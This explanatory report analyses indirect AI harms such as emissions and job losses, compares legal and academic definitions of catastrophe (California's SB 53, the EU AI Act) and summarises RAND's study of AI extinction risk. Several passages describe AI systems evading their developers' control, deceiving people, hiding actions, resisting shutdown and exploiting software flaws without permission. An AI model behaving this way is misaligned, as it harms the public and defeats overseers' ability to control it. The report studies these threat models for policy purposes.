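# Indirect harms from AI: which are serious, which could be catastrophic, and which claims are exaggerated

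## What counts as an indirect harm, a catastrophe and an exaggeration

Indirect harms from artificial intelligence (AI) come from building, powering and adopting the technology, not from anything an AI system says or does. For example, data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, cause carbon emissions and can raise electricity bills, and employers who adopt AI may stop hiring beginners. Researchers, campaigners, politicians and AI companies disagree about how large these harms are and whether any could become catastrophic, partly because people make several claims in one sentence.

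The claim "AI is burning the planet and taking our jobs" asserts a size (the harm affects the whole planet and everyone's jobs), a cause (AI, rather than cheap coal or high interest rates) and a degree of certainty (the harm is already happening). Any of these can be wrong while the others are right. Data centres do use power from fossil fuels, but that alone doesn't show how much they contribute to the world's emissions or how much of their work is for AI. An employer may cut staff and name AI as the reason when orders had already fallen. People who have seen good evidence for one half of the claim also tend to accept the other half without any.

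In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly break the much more severe claim that AI could eliminate humanity into steps. They argue that an initial failure, its spread, the failure of a safeguard and the loss of any realistic way to recover each need their own explanation, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the others.

### Direct, indirect and structural harm

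A direct harm comes from what an AI system outputs or does, or from a person using the system as a tool, as when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose or a fraudster clones a voice. An indirect harm comes from the building, powering or wide adoption of AI, and reaches people through markets, infrastructure or institutions. The same product can cause both. If a company's AI screening system wrongly rejects a good job applicant, the applicant suffers a direct harm. If the company then dismisses the recruiters who used to read the applications, their loss is indirect because the system's output didn't cause it. Likewise, a forged video that fools a voter does direct harm, but the harm is indirect when people who never saw a forgery come to distrust genuine video.

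Official definitions do not always separate direct from indirect harms. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, counts as an AI incident any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of a list of harms. That makes sense for a register of incidents, where leaving something out is a worse mistake than including too much. It is less useful for deciding what to do, because direct and indirect harms need different remedies. A developer can retrain a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but retraining an AI system would not restore the jobs of recruiters it had replaced.

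*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) offers a more useful division. At the time, analysts usually sorted the risks of AI into misuse, where somebody uses it unethically (a deepfake for political disruption, say), and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended (a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes). Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last link in a causal chain, the person or machine closest to the harm. They added a third category, structure, which covers how a technology shapes the environment people act in and the incentives they face. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on one prominent interpretation helped to start the war and to widen it. Historians still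 debate how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, but the example still illustrates a structural risk, because the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

They argue that in many such situations, changing one agent's behaviour would hardly affect the level of risk. Asking why a slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe list labour displacement under structure, alongside monopolistic markets and the erosion of privacy. Displacement follows if AI makes it more attractive to replace workers with capital. AI's own electricity use is not among their examples, but it meets their test, because a data centre that runs without a fault for honest customers still uses electricity, and if one company cancels the project, a competitor may well build it.

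Indirect harm is a broad term that covers both externalities and structural risks. Economists define an externality as a cost that a transaction imposes on somebody outside it, such as a neighbour's higher bill or dirtier air. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates externalities from structural risks, which it ties to feedback loops and cascading failures. Under this distinction, a bill that rises steadily with demand is an externality but not a structural risk.

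An indirect harm can come early or late in a chain of effects. Chin also separates first-order effects from the second-order effects they cause. For example, automation might cause mass unemployment, which might then cause political instability and social breakdown. Both the unemployment and the breakdown would be indirect harms of AI, but predicting the breakdown requires much more evidence, because we need evidence that AI would cause mass unemployment and also that the unemployment would lead to breakdown.

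Accident, misuse and structure are ways of looking at a harm more than separate categories. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the death an accident. Investigators later found, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

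### Serious, catastrophic and existential

A serious harm is one large enough to call for action, whether or not it could become a catastrophe. Its size depends on more than the number of people involved, since a harm can affect everyone on Earth and still be trivial. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describe the severity of a risk by its scope (how many people it would affect), its intensity (how badly) and its probability. Their chart of examples puts a global warming of 0.001 °C at global scope but imperceptible intensity, and a fatal car crash at personal scope but terminal intensity.

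Their definition of a global catastrophe includes an event that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage, even if some region is unharmed. It excludes an event that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake. They deliberately leave the definition vague for events between these two levels.

Scholars define catastrophe differently. Chin defines a catastrophic risk as one of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. The sections below use "catastrophic" in roughly that sense, except where a law such as California's sets its own threshold. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, meant events that might kill a tenth of the world's population, according to a HuffPost article about their report. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, a paper on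 the worst outcomes of climate change, define "global decimation" as a loss of 10% of humanity and global catastrophe as a loss of 25%. Both definitions also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food, all within years or decades. They chose 10% because a loss of that size has precedents and 25% because a loss of that size does not, and they concede that the figures are partly arbitrary. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, trace the 25% threshold to a definition that Atkinson gave in 1999.

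A little over 8 billion people are alive, so a quarter of humanity is about 2 billion, or 200 times the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic would consider enough for a catastrophe. Two people who both call a harm "catastrophic" may have death tolls this different in mind without realizing it.

Whether the influenza of 1918 counts as a global catastrophe depends on the definition. It killed as many as one person in twenty, by HuffPost's figure, which is at most half the one-tenth threshold. Bostrom and Cirkovic still include it in their list of past global catastrophes, and it was clearly a serious harm under either definition.

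A harm can therefore kill a great many people without being catastrophic, because the death toll stays below the threshold. Suppose pollution causes 20,000 early deaths a year. Over fifty years it kills a million people, which is serious by any standard but below Chin's threshold of several million and within the range that Bostrom and Cirkovic leave open. A harm may also fall short of catastrophe because society absorbs the loss, which Baum and Barrett think is the better reason. They call numerical thresholds arbitrary and prefer Baum and Handoh's 2014 definition, on which a global catastrophe is an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. On this view, whether the pollution was catastrophic depends on whether hospitals, governments and food supplies kept working. This definition explains why the threshold matters, which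 a round number does not. But a death toll is not a measure of resilience, and many lesser harms might also wear resilience down over time, a possibility that writers on accumulative risk study.

Existential risks differ from other catastrophic risks in more than scale. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines them as risks that threaten the entire future of humanity. Philosophers disagree about the details. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses among other things whether the loss is one of expected value or of potential. Kemp and colleagues find the usual wording, an enduring loss of humanity's long-term potential, too ambiguous to base a science on. For the cases below, a plainer definition is enough: human extinction, or a collapse or loss of human control that is never reversed.

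The key condition in that definition is permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future while people went on living, even in prosperity. A disaster from which the survivors recover would not be existential, even if it were unprecedented. But survivors might not recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit famously ranked extinction as vastly worse than the death of 99% of humanity. Baum and Barrett criticise this ranking because it assumes that the remaining 1% would quickly rebuild.

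### Exaggeration and understatement

A claim is an exaggeration when its stated size, probability or certainty is greater than its evidence supports, and an understatement when any of these is less. A forecast that AI will destroy most jobs can be an exaggeration. A promise that new technology always creates more jobs than it destroys can be an understatement, because it is also a claim about size, cause and certainty.

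A claim can be unproven without being exaggerated. As Intemann (2020) observes in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, virtually all scientific claims go beyond the existing evidence in order to generalise or predict. A claim can also mislead without being false. One of Intemann's examples is a 2016 *Washington Post* story about a stem cell treatment for stroke, under a headline about an experiment that had helped a patient walk. The trial had eighteen patients and could test whether the treatment was safe, but not whether it worked. The article said so, but it also dwelt on the "buzz" among neuroscientists and on one patient who had left a wheelchair, so a reader without training could easily come away believing that the treatment worked.

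Intemann's analysis of exaggerated benefits also applies to exaggerated dangers. In both cases, deciding whether a claim is exaggerated requires a value judgement about what the audience needs to know, and mechanical tests are unreliable. Some researchers count how often an article mentions risks and how often it mentions benefits, but an even count is weak evidence that the article is fair, because the risks may be smaller or larger than the benefits. Describing an unlikely disaster is not an exaggeration as long as the speaker says that it is unlikely.

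Climate researchers have argued about which of the two errors their field commits. Kemp and colleagues think it understates catastrophic risks. They blame a culture of erring "on the side of least drama" and the consensus procedures of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific panel, and they cite a text-mining study which found that the panel's reports underrepresented warming of 3 °C or more relative to its likelihood. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, replied that the panel also overemphasises catastrophe. By their count, about half of all scenario mentions in the recent reports on impacts were of the most extreme emissions scenarios, which they say experts now widely consider implausible. Both counts could be right, since one concerns temperatures and the other scenarios.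 Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, stood by their view that catastrophic climate risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

The two sides also worry about different harms. Kemp and colleagues argue that a society that never studies the bad cases cannot prepare for them. Burgess and colleagues point to the overpopulation forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s, which turned out wrong and contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion programmes in several countries. They also cite Sri Lanka's sudden ban on synthetic fertilisers and pesticides in 2021, which was a response to worries about pollution and helped to bring on an agricultural and economic crisis. These examples were chosen to make a point and do not show how often alarm leads to bad policy, but they do show that overstating a risk can cause harm.

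People arguing about AI often question the speaker's motives instead of examining the evidence. A company that warns of its own product's dangers may want to look powerful, or may want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, while a company that plays down the dangers has a product to sell. Such suspicions are sometimes correct, and they are a good reason to distrust a figure that nobody else can check. But a claim can be true even if whoever makes it stands to gain.

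*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) makes this point about critics who suspect that warnings of extinction serve to distract from present harms. Häggström argues that the core issue is whether the risk is real, because silencing the warnings is a mistake if it is, while there is a strong case for spending the effort elsewhere if it is not. Häggström, who mostly sympathizes with the people who study extinction risk, also speculates about the critics' psychology, but rightly does so only after arguing that their objections fail, whether or not one accepts those arguments.

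### Six questions for every case

The same six questions apply to each case below. The list is original to this report but draws on common practice in risk analysis. Baum and Barrett, for instance, build their assessments around what the risks are, how big they are, which actions would reduce them and by how much. Chin traces each risk from a hazard through an event to its consequences.

1. What outcome does the speaker claim? "Burning the planet" could mean a measurable addition to warming or an uninhabitable Earth, and no evidence can bear on the claim until somebody settles which.

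2. How large is it against a baseline? The baseline is the total to which the harm belongs, such as world emissions or total employment. If data centres produced 1% of the world's emissions, a 50% rise in theirs would raise the total by half of one per cent. Both figures would be accurate, and they would leave very different impressions.

3. How much of it is due to AI? This is the problem of attribution: what share of the harm would not have happened otherwise. Misinformation, economic shocks and cyber incidents all occur without advanced AI, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, so the work lies in showing how AI changes their likelihood, scale or speed.

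4. What are the causal steps, and what supports each? A chain of five steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has only about a one-in-three chance of running to the end. Against that, several chains may lead to the same outcome, so a weak link in one story does not make the outcome impossible. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, used step-by-step scenarios of this sort to ask whether AI could cause human extinction.

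5. What could stop or reverse it? A law, a price, a physical limit or a human decision can each act as a barrier; expensive electricity, for example, is itself a brake on building data centres. Anyone who relies on a barrier for reassurance owes some evidence that it will hold.

6. Does the stated certainty match the evidence? "Will" needs far more support than "could". But "could" is so easy to defend that it tells a listener very little until the speaker adds how likely the outcome is, or what would have to happen first.

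## California's legal definition of catastrophic risk

In September 2025 California became the first American state to pass a law on catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI models. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, whereas Chin's definition starts at several million deaths. But the law counts only harm from a single incident in which an AI model does one of three listed things. This can include the poisoning of 60 people but not the loss of a million jobs. The analysis that California's legislators had in front of them suggests that they didn't leave out slow harms because they thought them unimportant.

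### What the definition requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
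2. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm.
3. The harm passes one of two thresholds: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

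The statute requires both the harm and at least one of the three kinds of conduct. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, instead lists the casualty threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. On that reading, any harm above the threshold would count, including harm from pollution.

The grammar also leaves some doubt about whether "a single incident" applies to deaths or only to property damage. *SB 53* (2025), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, applies the phrase to both. The bill doesn't define "incident" or "material", so a court may eventually have to decide what they mean.

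The definition has four exclusions. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could find in much the same form outside an AI model, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from the model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares also does not count as property damage, so losses from a crash in AI stocks would not count towards the $1 billion threshold, even if they reached a trillion dollars.

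SB 53's main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers with revenues above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own, so when a harm falls outside the definition, the main effect is that developers have no duty under the law to assess and disclose it.

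From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. This review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed state safety standards, independent testing, a power to order emergency shutdowns, and limits on AI that designs its own successors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). These proposals would make the law much stricter, but they concern dangerous models rather than emissions or jobs.

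The law could also disappear. It gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict, and the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a policy institute in Washington.)

### Four examples

The table applies each condition to two sudden harms and two slow ones.

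| Condition | A nerve agent made with AI help kills 60 | An unsupervised AI cyberattack does $2 billion of damage | A year of data centre emissions | A million lost jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Material contribution by a frontier developer | Yes, if the help mattered | Yes | Doubtful for any one developer | Doubtful for any one developer |
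| More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage | Yes | Yes | Possibly, over the year | Probably not |
| Single incident | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Listed conduct | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In the weapon case, developers can hardly call the risk unforeseeable. The Assembly committee cites a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and get detailed instructions for making them, all within an hour. It is harder to establish how much the model contributed. If it only repeated information that is equally clear in a library book, the exclusion for public information applies and the 60 deaths don't count under the definition.

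Suppose an AI agent, acting on its own, breaks into a payments company and destroys records that cost $2 billion to replace. The loss of the records can count because the law covers intangible property, but the fall in the company's share price cannot. If a human hacker had directed every step, the attack would not match the second kind of conduct, and the loss would fall outside the definition unless the model had also evaded somebody's control.

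AI models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission (Ziosi et al., 2026, *Trust but Verify*). If an agent used one flaw to steal $2 million from each of a thousand companies, it is unclear whether that would count as one incident or a thousand. The loss would reach the threshold only if the thefts counted as one incident.

Pollution from powering data centres might cause more than 50 deaths over a year, but it would not meet the definition. A developer's "development" and "use" of a model plausibly include running the data centres that train it, and the developer knows how much electricity it buys. However, the emissions come continuously from many sites and mix with other pollution, so there is no single incident. Burning gas to power a computer is also not on the list of conduct. For the same two reasons, even the 20,000 early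 deaths a year in the earlier pollution example would not qualify.

At an illustrative $50,000 a year each, a million lost jobs would cost workers $50 billion in the first year if none of them found other work. That is fifty times the $1 billion threshold, but future wages are not property in the ordinary sense. Thousands of employers would also make the cuts at different times. If one very large employer dismissed all its workers on the same morning, a lawyer might argue that this was a single incident, but a model that does someone's work is not attacking a computer, committing a crime or escaping control.

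So the list of conduct is the firmer obstacle, and it also excludes some sudden disasters. If a gas turbine at a data centre exploded and killed 60 people, the deaths would meet the threshold in a single incident, but the explosion would not be a catastrophe under SB 53 because the model had done nothing on the list.

### Other official and company thresholds

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 and then rewrote it, copying California's definition of catastrophic risk. The new text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same threshold, kinds of conduct and exclusions, so all four examples get the same result as in California. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its enforcement is stricter than California's, as developers have 72 hours to report an incident and face penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

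American bills have become narrower over time. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a $500 million damage threshold and also covered grave harm to public safety and security, according to CSIS. Illinois, the third state to enact such a law, also uses 50 deaths and $1 billion as its thresholds.

The European Union's AI Act instead defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale through the businesses and products that use the model. The effect may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

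A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers should apply this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, those who sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must then look for other risks, and the code lists attributes that help identify them, such as whether a harm could arrive faster than anyone can respond, set off further harms or be hard to reverse. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions damage to democratic processes as one possible further risk.

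A million lost jobs could arguably qualify in Europe, because the models' capabilities would make the workers replaceable and the effect on society could be large. Emissions fit less well because they depend on how much electricity a model uses and where it comes from, so a weak, inefficient model could cause as much pollution as a highly capable one. The EU's definition of a serious incident does include serious harm to the environment, as CSIS points out, and the code gives developers 15 days to report it.

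In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress defined a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm human civilisation, or set it back, at the global scale, and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Neither definition includes a number, and the nerve agent and the cyberattack both fall far short of them. Such vague definitions would be unworkable in a law that fined companies, but the act only directs federal agencies to assess and plan for these risks.

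The AI companies have set their own thresholds far above California's. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The nerve agent that kills 60 people would fall far below that threshold. "Economic damage" is broader than property damage, and several years of lost wages from a million jobs could reach that figure. But the framework also reserves OpenAI's closest tracking for capabilities whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which unemployment usually is not.

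Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave similar figures as examples of catastrophe, but it counted only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened otherwise. Most indirect harms would fail that test. Companies can also change such definitions whenever they like. All five company frameworks that the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared with the EU code were dated between April and September 2025, and Anthropic's was already at version 2.2.

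### Why the law leaves out slow harms

It seems unlikely that legislators left out emissions and jobs because they thought them minor. The Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, which staff prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025, includes labour market disruption and environmental risks among the "systemic risks" of AI. It counts workforce displacement and environmental impacts among the harms that had already occurred, and describes widespread harm from malicious actors and loss of control as "more speculative", so the staff evidently thought the omitted harms were better established.

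Legislators may have had reasons other than those in the staff analysis. The law's findings mention only hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risk. But the law is on a subject other than jobs, so their omission is weak evidence that anyone thought them unimportant. A year later California enacted SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. This suggests that the state is somewhat willing to handle workplace harms separately, although the act would not stop an employer from replacing a whole department with AI.

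It is more plausible that legislators limited the duty to what a developer can foresee and control. A developer can test whether a model will help make a nerve agent and train it to refuse, but it can't find out by testing before release how many clerks its customers will dismiss. This explains fairly well why the definition omits job losses, but not why it omits emissions. A developer can predict its own electricity use better than a terrorist's actions, and it has some choice about where that electricity comes from.

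The committee gave another reason, which covers both. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto had advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee argued that each of the three kinds of conduct used to require an expert. Power station smoke and layoffs are old kinds of harm, so a test of novelty will tend to miss them, however much AI increases them.

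Lobbying also played a part in the final law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after pressure from the technology industry. The committee's list of late changes, which it says were made "to address opposition concerns", supports this. Legislators dropped mandatory audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Only one change on the list, the exclusion of share values, bears on slow or diffuse harm, so lobbying explains the light duties better than it explains the omission of emissions and jobs.

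### Whether to widen the definition

SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law, which is a good argument for widening it to cover slow harms. Ziosi and colleagues describe its purpose as producing evidence about AI's risks while policymakers still have too little to write firmer rules. Evidence about slow harms is also scarce, and developers have some of the missing data, such as how much electricity a model uses and which tasks their customers hand over to it. It also seems odd that the law makes a company assess the risk of 51 serious injuries in one incident but not the risk of a much larger number of deaths spread over a year.

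SB 53 would be hard to extend to indirect harms because its procedures suit emergencies. A company can't report an incident within 15 days if the harm has no date, and it can't say how many layoffs its model caused when employers use several models and also respond to interest rates and falling orders. Business groups complained that the phrase "specific and substantial danger", in the law's protections for whistleblowers, was too subjective, and a clause about social disruption would be more so. Even if extended, the law would not cover emissions from companies that run large data centres but train no frontier models.

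Widening the definition could even weaken environmental protection. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If the definition included emissions, a developer might argue that a county could no longer restrict pollution from its data centre. A rule that applied to all data centres would have a better chance of surviving, but the county might have to defend it in court.

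A separate law requiring companies to disclose their energy use and the effects of AI on employment would avoid most of these problems and could cover every large operator. The case for changing the "single incident" clause is stronger. Legislators could let related incidents count together, so a thousand thefts of $2 million by the same model would count as a $2 billion loss. Developers can already test for that kind of conduct, and the victims lose just as much whether the thefts happen in one night or over six months.

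## RAND's test of whether AI could cause human extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND examined whether AI could kill everyone, a far higher threshold than that of California's law, which starts at just over 50 casualties. Their report is a good example of sober risk analysis because they stated a hypothesis that evidence could refute and then reported the evidence against it. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but they couldn't rule it out. They also found that AI would not cause extinction merely by speeding up ordinary climate change, which bears directly on the claim that AI is burning the planet.

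### The hypothesis and the three threats

The RAND team tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the hypothesis seemed plausible because humans seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might use. The team's three members, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics about AI risk. They also doubted that policymakers could do much with forecasts of extinction, which often put its probability by 2100 between 0 and 10%. So they left aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed.

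One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one could not prove it, because someone might still think of one later. The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, so negative results for all three would have been reassuring only about those threats.

The team considered three nuclear scenarios, in which an AI was included in a government's decisions about nuclear weapons, misled the people in charge, or took control of the weapons without permission. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their conclusion that they could find no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by these means. Nine countries hold just over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer points out that these are too few to irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and that even the worst choice of targets would produce less ash than the impact that killed the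 dinosaurs. This is the team's firmest finding because it rests on physical totals, and an AI can't launch warheads that don't exist, no matter how clever it is. The limit depends on the present stockpile, though, and would be weaker if an AI had decades to build more.

The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. If a disease infected all 8 billion people and killed 99.99% of them, 800,000 would survive, and Vermeer thinks that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors, the disease would have to kill 99.99995%.

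The 800,000 survivors would be scattered. If they were spread evenly, a city of a million would have 100 of them and a town of 10,000 would have one, and many might die of hunger or injury before they found each other. But the calculation assumes that everybody catches the disease. If 1% of people isolated themselves and never caught it, 80 million would survive however deadly it was. Vermeer also considers isolated communities the main obstacle to extinction, since an AI would need some way to reach them. The team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but they did not rule it out.

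Whether climate change could cause human extinction depends on the gases involved. The team found that if AI only accelerated the warming that people already cause, humanity would survive, because people would move to wherever remained habitable, even to the poles. Warming that drove the last people to the poles would still be a catastrophe by almost any definition. But anyone who claims that data centre emissions could cause human extinction needs to identify a mechanism other than carbon dioxide.

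The exception is the deliberate production of far stronger greenhouse gases on an industrial scale. The team called this a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear how AI would help to cause it. People might therefore not need AI to carry it out.

Combining threats could make each easier to carry out, and the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. The Sociable quotes the team's warning that extinction could remain a high risk even if a viable population survived. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the scholarship, also treats extinction as seemingly unlikely but impossible to rule out, and points to past cataclysms that might wipe people out if they happened today.

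Extinction is a much higher threshold than catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least a quarter of humanity. A disease that killed all but 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people would kill about four times that many, yet it would still not count as extinction under RAND's test. RAND's finding that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction is therefore no reason to worry less about an AI that helps to start one.

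### What an AI would need

The team identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide its actions for long enough;
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

An AI that lacked any of these four abilities would fail, according to Vermeer. One of them is the ability to run without people. As people died, power stations and data centres would stop working, and the AI could stop with them before it killed the last survivors. The team concluded that none of their extinction scenarios could happen by accident. However, Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally.

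According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These abilities overlap heavily with RAND's list. But a judgement about existing systems goes out of date quickly, and by September 2026 Axios could already cite recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

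### Breaking a scenario into steps

RAND's team reasoned about steps and obstacles, much as safety engineers do. Engineers' best-known method is probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme and is now common in the nuclear industry. At a nuclear power plant, engineers list the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate how likely each one is, to find where another safeguard would help most. They can use an event tree, which starts from a fault and branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail, or a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and traces back through what must have happened first.

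*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method is hard to apply to AI. An engineer can measure how often a pump fails and combine that with the failure rates of other parts. A modern AI model doesn't divide into such parts, there is little or no history of the worst failures, and the system may get around a safeguard in a way the risk analysis didn't include. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

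They propose that an assessor trace a pathway from some feature of an AI system, such as a capability or its access to other systems, to the harm people would suffer. The assessor then places the severity and likelihood in broad bands, which may each span a factor of ten, rather than estimating them precisely, and records the evidence and assumptions. Someone who disagrees with the result can then find the step that caused the disagreement.

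Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors who disagree to compare their reasons and choose the highest reasonable estimate, so that they don't understate a risk. This suits a company deciding whether to add a safeguard, but it can push the result well above a best guess. If assessors put 60% on each of five steps when their best guess was 40%, the combined probability would rise from about 1% to almost 8%. When Wisakanto and colleagues described the tool, it was also an early version in its first user tests, so its estimates had no track record.

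Sienicki and Sienicki use a pathway-and-barrier approach, without numerical estimates, to examine what would carry a process from each stage to the next and what could stop it. In a sudden catastrophe, a dangerous AI process has serious effects in the real world, and those effects spread. Attempts to intervene fail, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and people cannot recover. Barriers can break this chain at many points. The AI may lack permission to act, a regulator may block its release, operators may shut it down, or survivors may rebuild. Chin likewise diagrams pathways, including environmental harm, to find where people could interrupt a particular scenario.

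Sienicki and Sienicki also divide existential risk into two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the probability that, if a catastrophe happens, people survive, keep or rebuild a civilisation, and keep meaningful influence over it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening and Q were 95%. The first part of the sum would be 10% × 5%, or 0.5%.

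RAND's team mainly studied whether people would survive, which is only one of the three things Q requires. They did not study the second part of the sum, which covers outcomes without a sudden disaster, such as a slow and permanent loss of human influence.

The formula also shows that a better chance of recovery does not always mean lower risk. For example, if 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe and 10 of those end in extinction, the chance of surviving a catastrophe is 90%. If a new safeguard prevents 60 of the recoverable catastrophes and 2 of the extinctions, 38 catastrophes remain, of which 8 end in extinction. The chance of surviving a catastrophe falls to 79%, even though catastrophe and extinction are both less likely than before.

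### How multiplying steps can mislead

The five-step chain described earlier, with an 80% chance at each step, had about a one-in-three chance of being completed. At 50% a step, the chance falls to about 3%, so a moderate difference in confidence about each step changes the result tenfold.

| Chance of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
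| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

Multiplying the probabilities of each step is a useful check on a vivid story, because each added step can only lower the total. But an analyst can also make a scenario look unlikely by describing it in more detail. Suppose someone splits each of five 80% steps in two and gives every half 80% as well. The total drops from 33% to 11%, although the scenario is the same. To be consistent, they should have given each half about 89%.

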